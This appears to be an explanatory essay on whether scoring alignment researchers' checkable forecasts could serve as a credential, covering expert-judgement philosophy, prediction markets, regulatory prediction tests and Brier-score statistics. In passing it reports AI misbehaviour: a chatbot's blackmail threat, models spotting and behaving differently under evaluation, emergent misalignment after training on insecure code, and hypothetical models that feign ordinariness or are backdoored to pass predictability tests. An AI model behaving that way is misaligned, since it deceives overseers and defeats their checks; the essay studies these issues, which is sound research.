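# Scoring alignment researchers on checkable near-term predictions as a credential

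## Why it is hard to tell who is an alignment expert

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The problem exists because developers don't write the behaviour of a modern AI model by hand. They train the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it with further examples and feedback, and the resulting behaviour can surprise them. A model is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of the people who made it or use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a mild case in which an early version of a leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail, which no one had intended. The review also covers more serious possibilities, such as systems that conceal their actions or resist shutdown.

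Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, including company procedures and government standards, and "alignment" for the technical problem at its core. Governments, companies and funders increasingly want advice on alignment, but they have no good way to tell whose advice is worth having, mostly because of the subject itself.

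### No agreed measure of success

Researchers who try to make AI more capable can quickly tell whether they have succeeded. They train a model, test it on a benchmark (a fixed set of problems), change something and test it again. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why alignment researchers can't do the same. They ultimately need to know whether an advanced model will take harmful actions once people rely on it. Testing this directly would mean putting the model where it could do serious damage, which nobody can do safely.

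Researchers therefore study stand-ins. They test models for honesty, look for warning signs inside the network, and build "model organisms", which are models they train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Someone then has to judge how far each result carries over to the systems that people worry about. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

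It is hard to tell who is an alignment expert partly because alignment researchers have to show that certain failures will not happen, including in conditions that no one has tried. Navaie points out that a score of 99.9% on a test is less informative here than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Models have also become better at noticing tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they now regularly identify evaluation prompts. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, passing the test is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

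Today's models behave fairly well, but their behavior does not settle who is right about alignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that become more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, judges most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) but remains very worried. People can still read a transcript of what a current model did and see whether something is wrong. Once a system is smarter than its overseers, its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch, so the overseers would no longer have reliable answers to check it against. Jan Leike, another long-standing alignment researcher, has seen the same few years of progress and writes in *Alignment is not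 solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah. At the easy end, alignment is like building a steam engine, where engineers can find faults and fix them one by one. Further along it is like the Apollo moon programme, and at the hard end it is like P versus NP, an unsolved problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks the evidence so far has not ruled out Apollo. A researcher could put alignment at the steam-engine end without disputing any transcript, because the disagreement is about systems that do not exist yet.

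Estimates of the chance of outright catastrophe vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates by prominent people, which range from under 0.01% to 99.9%. The list is second-hand, and the people on it did not all mean the same thing by catastrophe, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton's figure is 10–20%, Bengio's is 20% and LeCun's is below 0.01%. Winners of the same prize can therefore disagree by more than a factor of a thousand on how dangerous AI is.

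Experts probably disagree about misalignment risk partly because they lack past cases on which to base estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found more disagreement about misalignment than about risks such as cybercrime, for which past cases exist.

### What a credential does in a settled field

Patients rely on a surgeon's licence rather than examining the surgeon's technique. The licence deserves some trust because, over many years, patients recovered more often under some treatments than under others, the profession recorded this in its textbooks, and examiners failed candidates who had not learned it. Engineers' licences work in much the same way, based on which bridges stood and which failed. Many bad surgeons still hold licences, but results keep coming in, and if a profession licensed people on the wrong grounds, deaths would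 sooner or later reveal the mistake.

Some fields have numerical safety targets. In commercial aviation, American regulators' guidance sets a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie suggests that alignment learn from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, but does not propose copying aviation's figure. Alignment has no accident statistics from which to calculate such a figure, and no settled list of ways a system can fail.

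Alignment researchers hold doctorates, publish papers, work at famous laboratories and have their colleagues' respect, but these signs of expertise all rest on the opinion of other researchers, who also lack outcomes to judge by. Researchers don't check each other's results much either. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers for an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim, and found none. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the true rate of such checks could be as high as about 28%. Nine of the ten papers seriously discussed their own limitations, which is to the field's credit, but that doesn't replace an outside check.

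Experts can also agree on something false. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. That mistake hurt nobody, but a wrong theory of alignment might be discovered only after someone had relied on it to deploy a dangerous system.

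An outsider who can check a proof line by line hardly needs to know whether its author is an expert. But outsiders cannot check the output of much alignment work, so they have to judge it mostly by who or what produced it. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes these two ways of evaluating research, by looking at the output or by looking at whatever produced it.

In 2026, alignment research may well be done by an AI system. Laboratories have begun to hand parts of the work to AI. In August, Anthropic described agents that search the literature, propose a way to correct one specific fault in a model, and test it. An objective benchmark measured whether a fix worked, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own claims. But Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* starts from the expectation that people will find it harder and harder to avoid leaving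 decisions to AI systems, eventually including most of the work of aligning the next generation. Such systems would need good judgement where feedback is poor or absent and where humans cannot check the result. Somebody will have to decide whether to trust that judgement, and whether to trust it over a human researcher's. A doctorate or a good reputation among colleagues is not much help in comparing the two.

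### A forecast that can be checked

One proposal, which has several versions, is to ask human or AI researchers for predictions that will soon turn out true or false, and to record the results.

Suppose a colleague shows an alignment researcher 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that has a security hole the answer doesn't mention. The colleague is about to train a capable model on this data and asks whether the model will then behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. The researcher writes down "30%" and the date. This is a forecast, a stated probability for something whose answer is not yet known.

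Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, training OpenAI's GPT-4o on such a file. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In one answer it declared that AI should enslave humans, and in another it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. When the team changed the file so that users openly asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class, nothing similar happened. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow harmful task.

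A forecast is only useful as evidence if people can agree afterwards on whether it came true. "Will the model behave badly?" is too vague, because it leaves open how often, on what questions and in whose opinion. A resolvable question has an answer that will be settled publicly, by a fixed date and by criteria written in advance. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets such criteria for more than 5,000 questions, which were put to AI forecasters but could also have been put to people. Each question names a model, a set of training data and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To settle it, the team give the model 200 multiple-choice questions before and after training, each with exactly one misaligned option. The answer is yes if the model picks the misaligned options significantly more often after training, and by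 a wider margin than harmless training would produce. Chen and colleagues call the multiple-choice test a proxy for misbehaviour, and people may disagree about how good a proxy it is, but the answer to each forecasting question is still clear.

A probability alone does not make a forecast checkable. In early 2024 Hubinger gave a 20–25% chance that training AI by rewarding it for results on long real-world tasks would lead to catastrophic misalignment. His belief is clear, but the forecast has no date, and by the time it had obviously come true, scoring it would no longer matter to anyone.

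A prediction record lists a person's or an AI system's dated forecasts and how each turned out. The list has to be long because a single forecast of 30% is compatible with either result. The questions also have to be hard enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones, and on the evidence so far, questions about narrow training are. Such training does not reliably make models misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, became consistently misaligned. In the cases that Chen and colleagues held back for testing, the answer was yes about 22% of the time.

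Researchers did not expect the original result either. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the team ran a small survey without revealing what they had found, and that people did not expect it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* mentions a survey of experts, perhaps the same one, whose design was fixed in advance, and those experts also failed to predict the result. This complicates using forecasts as a credential, because the experts may have known less about alignment than their reputations suggested, or they may have known a good deal about it but lacked the separate skill of predicting the outcome of a strange new experiment.

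The same doubt arises with people who forecast well. A domain expert has recognised training or research in the field a question is about (here, someone who has published on alignment or trains models for a living). A generalist has no such background and forecasts on all sorts of subjects, from elections to epidemics, often by asking how frequently similar things have happened before. That method would help on the questions about narrow training. A generalist who knew only the 22% figure, and had no idea how a neural network learns, could answer 22% every time and still do better than a specialist with a confident but mistaken theory.

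A researcher with a good prediction record might understand why training changes models the way it does, or might just as well have a narrower skill, such as a good feel for base rates and for how the next experiment in a familiar series tends to go. An adviser on systems that nobody can yet test should have the understanding, so whether a prediction record can serve as a credential in alignment depends on which of the two it reflects.

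## Proposals to certify researchers by their predictions

### Checking an expert without being one

The case for judging experts by their predictions is older than the alignment debate. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice lacks the time or ability to learn the subject, so she has to judge the people instead of their claims. She could consider the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and other third-party appraisals, signs of bias, or each expert's past record. Goldman thinks the past record may be her best evidence.

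Arguments don't help her much, because she can't check most of the premises and a practised debater may sound better informed than a real expert. Agreement among experts is also worth less than it looks, and Goldman shows why with a little probability. Suppose an expert, X, believes a hypothesis H. The novice should raise her confidence in H according to the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

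If an expert, X, would believe a hypothesis, H, 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a novice who learns that X believes H should multiply her odds on H by 4. If a second expert, Y, also believes H, she should multiply again by the ratio for Y, calculated on the assumption that X already believes H. If Y reached the view independently and is as reliable as X, that ratio is also 4, for a total of 16. If Y believes whatever X believes, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y shares X's belief only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. People who work in one field have often learned from the same few colleagues, so a novice who counts the experts who agree seldom knows how many of their opinions are independent.

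Credentials have a similar weakness, since they too rest on other experts' opinions. Goldman also distinguishes knowing the answers to a field's main questions from knowing the evidence and who holds which view. Somebody who is largely wrong on the main questions can still know the literature thoroughly. The main questions in alignment are still open, so a doctorate in the field mostly certifies knowledge of the literature.

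Goldman argues that a novice may be able to judge whether an expert's old claims were right even if she can't judge the expert's current ones, because a claim she can't check at one time may be one she can check later. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether that was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see for themselves.

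An expert repeatedly makes claims that novices cannot yet check. Later the novices can check them, and they find that the claims are true and that the expert made them beforehand. The best explanation is that the expert has some information or method that novices lack. Novices can draw this conclusion without knowing what the method is, so people who can't follow an astronomer's calculations still have good reason to trust the astronomer about the next eclipse.

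For this to work, novices must be able to recognise the outcome and know what the expert predicted, and the correct predictions must be too numerous or too difficult to explain by luck. Goldman's examples have a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will relieve an illness, or which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the moon. A typical alignment forecast is much easier to get right by luck. "Will this training make the model deceptive?" has two possible answers, and on Chen and colleagues' test questions somebody who always answered "no" would usually have been right.

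Novices often can't find experts' track records. A juror, for example, can't look up how accurate the expert witnesses have been. Goldman thinks a few verified experts can partly make up for this. If people with proven records train students or assess colleagues, novices can reasonably extend some trust to those students and colleagues, although some good experts teach badly. On this view, a scheme for certifying alignment researchers wouldn't have to score everybody.

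Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that track records fail novices in the lasting disputes where they most need help. For example, if a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work, the customer knows that he can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In long disputes, the experts also disagree about what counts as success. Success can be hard to judge even by deaths, which are among the easiest things to count. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, while other research finds that total deaths tend to fall in a recession. Levy argues that where a track record is clear and relevant, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

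Levy's last point is less convincing for alignment, where hardly anyone has kept a usable record. Writing the criteria in advance also prevents most disputes over whether a forecast came true, but researchers can still disagree about whether correctly predicting results on today's models has any bearing on a far more capable system. An adviser who tells a company to delay a model is also in the mechanic's position, because if nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether the delay was necessary.

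### Three uses of a score

How much damage Levy's objection does depends on what people want the score for.

The least demanding use is to rule out overconfident people. Suppose a researcher calls ten separate results 95% likely and only five of them happen. If the 95% had been justified, a result this bad would occur less than once in ten thousand tries. Even a short record can therefore show that a researcher's "95%" is too confident. This use still assumes that people who are badly overconfident about next month's experiment are at least as overconfident about the next decade. That assumption seems mild, since people get much less feedback on their predictions about the next decade.

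Ranking candidates for a job, a grant or a place on a panel takes more evidence. The candidates have to answer the same questions, or equally hard ones, and enough questions that luck doesn't decide the order. Whoever is choosing also has to want the skill that the questions measure. A ranking of forecasters is useful for hiring forecasters, but less obviously useful for hiring people to design safer training methods.

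The most demanding use of such a credential is to justify deferring to a person on unresolved questions, such as whether a much more capable model would hide its aims. This requires a reason to think that whatever made the person right on checkable questions also works on unresolved ones. In Goldman's example the reason is easy to find, because the next eclipse follows the same laws as the last one. Adding more resolved questions makes a record more reliable, but it doesn't provide that reason. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by scoring people on how well they predict other people's judgements.

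### Betting on scientific claims

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson complains that universities reward researchers more for telling a good story and pleasing insiders than for being right. He wants a score that would change these rewards, and proposes betting markets on open scientific questions, which he calls "idea futures". Anyone could bet, with or without a degree. Someone would word each claim carefully, and a judging organisation chosen beforehand would agree to rule on it later.

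A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if the claim turns out true, and the other pays $10 if it turns out false. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one coupon will pay. A buyer who believes the claim keeps the first coupon and sells the other. If the first coupon trades at $3.20, the price implies a chance of about 32% that the claim is true. The judges' fee comes out of the value of the coupons, so traders have a reason to sell their coupons and settle before the judges begin. When there is too little money in the market to pay the judges, a lottery either multiplies that money or reduces it to nothing.

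People who bet well would make money. Those who agreed to have their trades published would also earn a reputation score, in its simplest form the current value of a trader's holdings divided by what the trader paid for them. Hanson suggests that such scores might compete with publication counts as a way to evaluate people. He describes Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles, who bet against a bookmaker that used the British weather service's odds. Over six months Corbyn won 80% of about 25 bets a month, but the weather service still declined to take him seriously. Hanson thinks he had earned the right to a hearing. He puts the probability of such a run by luck between one in 200 and one in 10^20, depending on how independent the bets were. Many of the wins may have come from a few spells of weather, and an outsider would need to know whether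 they did before giving Corbyn much credit.

Hanson would use reputation scores to rank people, but on unresolved questions he would have the press and policymakers go by the market price. Anyone who thought a particular expert knew better than the market could bet on that expert's side. People can trade on questions that take a long time to settle, because they can sell a coupon long before the judges rule, much as a fifty-year-old can buy a forty-year bond. But Hanson admits that few people would bet on nuclear war destroying most of civilisation, even if they thought it likely. Few would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, either. Forecasts about advanced AI often predict something very like one of these two outcomes, so a market would work worst on the questions that matter most to alignment.

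Economists eventually tried the idea on science. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) describes a market where traders bet on which psychology papers would fail to replicate, meaning that other researchers who repeated the study would not get the same result. The market began when the economist Anna Dreber wondered how good her instincts were about a study she found "cute, but unlikely to be true", and a friend told her about Hanson's paper. Prices in such a market estimate how likely each paper is to replicate, but rating the traders would also require publishing each one's results, as Hanson wanted.

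### Recruiting and tracking people who forecast about AI

Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) reviews whether skilled amateur forecasters really beat experts. It ends by suggesting that people who want forecasts about AI might do better to recruit competent machine-learning researchers who are keen on forecasting than to rely on generalists. Leech and Yagudin give this only a 40% probability. They reason that predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow takes some understanding of how models work, and that researchers might resist forecasting less if their colleagues were doing it. Whoever ran the scheme would still select forecasters by their performance.

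Under this proposal, researchers would predict AI progress, and those who scored well would join the forecasters. Using scores to rank people is fairly safe here because the job is the same as the test. One commenter, who had co-written a paper on geopolitical forecasting, wanted something closer to a credential. This commenter thought the main promise of forecasting platforms was "identifying [experts] more reliably" than a doctorate does, rather than beating them. A score would have to meet a much higher standard for this use, because it would have to show expertise in a subject as well as skill at forecasting it.

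Unlike the two suggestions above, a March 2026 proposal would cover people who prefer not to forecast on the record. It calls for a public website where visitors could look up anyone whom others defer to about AI, such as a laboratory researcher or a public intellectual, and see all of that person's past predictions. The site would collect forecasts from platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, where people put probabilities on public questions, and search interviews, posts and podcasts for more. Anyone could submit a prediction, and moderators would review it before adding it to the person's record.

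The author complains that vague predictions are rewarded, since nobody can hold the speaker to them. Vagueness is also the main difficulty for the site, because most podcast remarks are not resolvable questions. The moderators would either turn a remark into a precise claim or give up on numerical scores and record their impression of whether the speaker was right. Such impressions could expose somebody who has been loudly and repeatedly wrong, so the site might help rule people out, but they could hardly rank two careful people. The site is meant to help readers decide whom to defer to, which is the use that needs the strongest evidence.

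The author sees some of the dangers. Somebody could build a good record and then use it to win support for a bad prediction at the worst moment. Readers might also copy whoever scored highest, and then copy each other. The author would therefore list only "inside views", forecasts that people reach by their own reasoning. The copying problem is that of Goldman's blind follower again, since ten forecasters who all copy the leader supply only one independent opinion.

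The AI Prophecy Index (2025) is a small existing site of this kind. In spring 2026 it listed 56 predictions by three people who write about the future of AI, Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra. Its editors judge the predictions with help from an AI system, and its headline figure is the hit rate among those they consider settled. Some verdicts are generous. For example, the editors used total cloud-computing revenue to confirm a prediction that big technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026, while noting that the companies don't report AI revenue separately. Several predictions closest to alignment have no verdict, including one that training might teach models to deceive more carefully. A hit rate also ignores how confident each person was.

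### Testing whether developers can predict their own models

Two other proposals deal directly with how models behave, but they would test companies rather than researchers. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes that after developers test and release a model, users do things with it that no tester thought of. He therefore proposes "prediction evaluations", which would check whether testers understand what their own results imply for new situations.

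Chan's main example is a hypothetical government licensing scheme for high-risk models. The developer submits a model along with its test results. The regulator then prepares new tests of the same general kind, with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer's staff in a controlled setting where the staff can't run the model on the tests. The staff predict whether the model will succeed on each one. After the tests are run, the regulator compares the predictions with the results. If the staff did little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release until their predictions improved.

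Chan's scheme would mainly use scores to rule people out, because a developer who can't predict the model's results on some extra tests probably can't predict its behaviour in the real world either. A good score would make the developer's claims about that model more credible, but it would not justify a general reputation. Chan suspects that understanding one kind of use, such as cyberattacks, may not carry over to another.

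It is also hard to say what a good score is. Chan gives 50% accuracy as roughly what guessing would achieve, but that is only right if about half the answers are yes. Chan also suggests a better standard, which is to compare the developer with outsiders who know only basic facts such as the model's size. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, because the developer may then release something harmful. But if regulators punished underestimates more heavily, developers would learn to exaggerate, so Chan would have the regulator grade the reasoning as well as the answers. Chan acknowledges that the whole exercise may not be worth the trouble, since running more tests might be simpler and everybody may predict about equally badly.

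Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed a much stricter test in June 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Turner wanted governments to bar developers from going ahead with powerful models unless they could predict these probabilities. The government would supply hundreds of varied prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about what humans finally did in 2042. Without running the model, the developers would predict its most likely next tokens and their probabilities. Their average error would have to stay below a fixed limit. They could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems to the same standard.

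Turner reasoned that developers who could do this would have to understand the model, so those who passed would tend to have a high level of alignment expertise. Turner thought that developers probably couldn't pass even for a toy model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters without a serious effort, and was content for the rule to delay new models for a long time.

Evan Hubinger had already doubted the link between prediction and understanding in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He argued that someone could predict today's models fairly well by becoming very good at guessing how web text continues or, if any method were allowed, by training a similar model and watching what it did. Neither would give them the understanding that matters for safety. Turner's rule against unpredictable helpers blocks the second method, but Hubinger's reply to Turner described a worse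 case, in which a very capable model merely pretends to be an ordinary predictor of web text. Its developers might predict it well on every prompt the government supplied and learn nothing about what it would do once it had a good opportunity to act against them. Another critic argued that a developer could cheat by training the model to be stupid, and so easy to predict, unless the prompt began with a secret code that the government didn't have.

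Turner expected developers to pass the test on weaker models first, and so considered Hubinger's case unlikely. Within days, though, Turner agreed that a pass could not be enough to certify a model as safe, and kept the test as one among several. The score was originally meant to justify trust on an unresolved question, whether the model was safe, but after this concession it could only block a model that failed. Turner withdrew the proposal in March 2024 for a different reason, no longer believing that such models would turn out to be secretly hostile. That reason has no bearing on whether good predictions show understanding.

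Hubinger would prefer to test understanding itself, but *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* leaves open how to do so. In the discussion below the essay, he suggested some starting points, such as asking developers to remove a fault from a model solely by deleting some of its training data, or to explain every past failure. The data-deletion test would be very expensive because it requires retraining the model.

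### What is running in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no public scheme appears to score alignment researchers on their predictions of how models will behave, though several current or recent exercises cover parts of the idea.

The closest existing scheme that scores named people is a yearly survey on AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about advanced AI, runs it with AI Digest. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the second round, which closed in January. The questions cover benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and similar topics. In the 2025 round, 413 people took part, and three of the group's own staff appeared by name on the public leaderboard, in 10th, 16th and 41st place. A colleague who decided how to resolve and score the questions stayed anonymous. That was sensible, but anyone using the leaderboard as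 a credential would still want a referee from outside the group.

The survey also gives some evidence about whose views to defer to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis written with both organisers, links the survey to the view that automating AI research will cause a surge in capabilities and a range of dangers. According to the AI Futures Project, forecasters who expected machines to match humans at every cognitive task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. One year of results gave outsiders no reason to prefer either group's view on the longer-term question. Further rounds might show a difference between the groups, but so far the scores are more useful for identifying individuals who forecast benchmarks well.

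Other exercises score AI systems or compare groups. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament in early 2026 in which 173 AI bots answered 297 forecasting questions about events in the following months. Developers also test such systems on past events that they withheld from the training data. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters (generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who predicted the result of a randomised trial on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The format comes close to what an alignment scheme would need, because specialists predicted the result of a particular experiment before seeing it, but the aim was to put the trial's results in context, not to certify anyone.

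A scheme for alignment researchers could start from the questions Chen and colleagues have written, but nobody appears to have published how well alignment researchers do on them.

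## How a record is scored, how many questions it needs and how it can be gamed

If alignment researchers answered the questions that Chen and colleagues have written, someone would still have to turn several hundred probabilities into a score. An outsider would then want to know how much of the difference between two scores was luck, and whether anyone had improved their score without forecasting better.

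### Turning probabilities into a score

The most common rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score on one question is

(p − o)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. A researcher who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some tournaments add the squared gap for "no" to the squared gap for "yes", which doubles all these numbers.

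The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose an event has probability q and a forecaster says p. The expected Brier score is

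q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can reduce. The term (p − q)² reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. The expected logarithmic score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score is highest at p = q.

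Some sensible-looking rules reward exaggeration instead of honest forecasts. If organisers averaged the gap between the forecast p and the outcome o without squaring it, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a gap of 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

Proper scoring rules can disagree about which forecaster is better. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, where one forecaster says 90% and another says 51%. The Brier score favours the 51% forecast, while the spherical score, a less common proper rule, favours the 90% forecast.

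In alignment, the choice of scoring rule matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of trials and a researcher puts the chance at 0.01%. This mistake worsens the researcher's Brier score by about 0.0001 per question on average, a hundredth of the penalty for saying 60% when the truth is 70%. Under the logarithmic score, the average penalty is 0.036 for the first mistake and 0.022 for the second. However, anyone who says 0% and is wrong even once gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

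A Brier score also combines two abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. If a statistician groups a person's forecasts by the probability stated, the score splits exactly into

calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency.

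Somebody who answered 22%, the overall rate of yes, to every one of Chen and colleagues' test questions would have perfect calibration, no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.172. A researcher who could sort the questions into one half with a 4% chance of yes and another half with a 40% chance, and who forecast those probabilities, would also have perfect calibration, but her Brier score would be better, at 0.139. A credential based on calibration alone would rate the two equally, although only the researcher knows anything about particular models.

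Discrimination also seems to distinguish very good forecasters. The Good Judgment Project competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. Each season, the project labelled the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared their combined forecasts with those of a larger crowd of ordinary participants. The two crowds had nearly the same calibration error, 0.009 against 0.008 when they forecast in teams. The superforecasters' whole advantage came from discrimination, 0.44 against 0.37 on the doubled scale.

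### How many questions it takes to separate two people

Ana and Ben are two researchers who forecast the same questions, each with a true probability of 70%. Ana always says 70% and Ben always says 60%. When the event happens, Ana's Brier score is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't, her score is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). On average she gains

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

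per question. That small gain is hard to see, because the result of each question jumps between +0.07 and −0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.092.

Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gain is 0.092/√n. Statisticians commonly look for a gap of at least two standard errors, and Ana's expected lead reaches that size at about 336 questions. Even then, her actual lead will fall short about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower it as to raise it. She would need about 680 questions to have an 80% chance of a lead of at least two standard errors.

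More generally, if Ana states the true probability q and Ben is off by d, the number of questions needed for an expected lead of two standard errors is

16 q(1 − q)/d²

Halving Ben's error therefore quadruples the number. If Ben says 50%, 84 questions are enough, but if he says 65%, Ana needs 1,344.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) reaches similar numbers for a tournament in which one contestant knows every true probability and another is always ten percentage points off. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, explain that scoring forecasts takes so much data because the right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but each question resolves only as yes or no.

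These calculations assume that the questions' outcomes are independent, but in alignment research they often aren't. A team may train one model on one file and then measure ten kinds of failure. If the training made the model worse in general, several answers will be yes together. When questions come in groups of ten and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Telling Ana and Ben apart then takes about 940 questions.

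A busy researcher could forecast about one new result a week, or 50 a year, though this is a guess. Seasons of the Good Judgment Project had between 85 and 147 questions over about nine months, but the organisers could ask about anything in world politics.

| Ben says (truth is 70%) | Independent questions | Years at 50 a year | Questions in correlated groups of ten | Years at 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
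| 50% | 84 | 1.7 | 235 | 4.7 |
| 60% | 336 | 6.7 | 940 | 19 |
| 65% | 1,344 | 27 | 3,760 | 75 |

Models change completely in much less than 19 years, so nobody could build such a record on comparable questions. A yearly record could distinguish Ana from Ben if his predictions were badly wrong, but not if they were only a little worse than hers.

A researcher could answer several hundred of Chen and colleagues' questions in a few weeks, which would reduce the time needed to build a record but not the correlation between questions. With a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand questions about one trained model carry no more information than five independent ones. Organisers would therefore get a more reliable score by adding models and kinds of training data than by adding questions about each model. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if every question is a copy of the same one, no contest can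 reliably find the best forecaster, however many questions it has. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) looks for a measure of correlation that organisers could use to judge when finding the best forecaster is feasible.

Showing that someone forecasts better than the base rate may take fewer questions. The researcher who could sort questions into 4% and 40% cases would expect to beat a constant forecast of 22% by two standard errors after about 70 independent questions. Ruling out badly overconfident people can take even fewer, because their d² is large.

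### Luck among many candidates

If 100 people answer 20 yes/no questions by tossing a coin, about two of them will get 15 or more right. An organiser who certified everyone with at least 15 correct answers would have an 88% chance of certifying at least one coin-tosser. Each certificate would look convincing on its own, because a single coin-tosser has only about a 1 in 50 chance of scoring that high.

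An organiser can allow for this by requiring each candidate to beat the baseline by more standard errors. With 100 candidates, a lead of about 3.3 standard errors gives roughly the same protection as a lead of 1.6 does with one candidate. Raising the requirement from two standard errors to 3.3 takes about 2.7 times as many questions.

Luck also affects who comes first. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with about 100 questions and many contestants of varying ability. Although the better of any two contestants usually beats the other, the winner was less likely than intuition suggests to be among the handful of best forecasters. When the field included very accurate people, the winner was usually not one of the most accurate. This happens because mediocre contestants far outnumber excellent ones, and some of the mediocre ones will be lucky.

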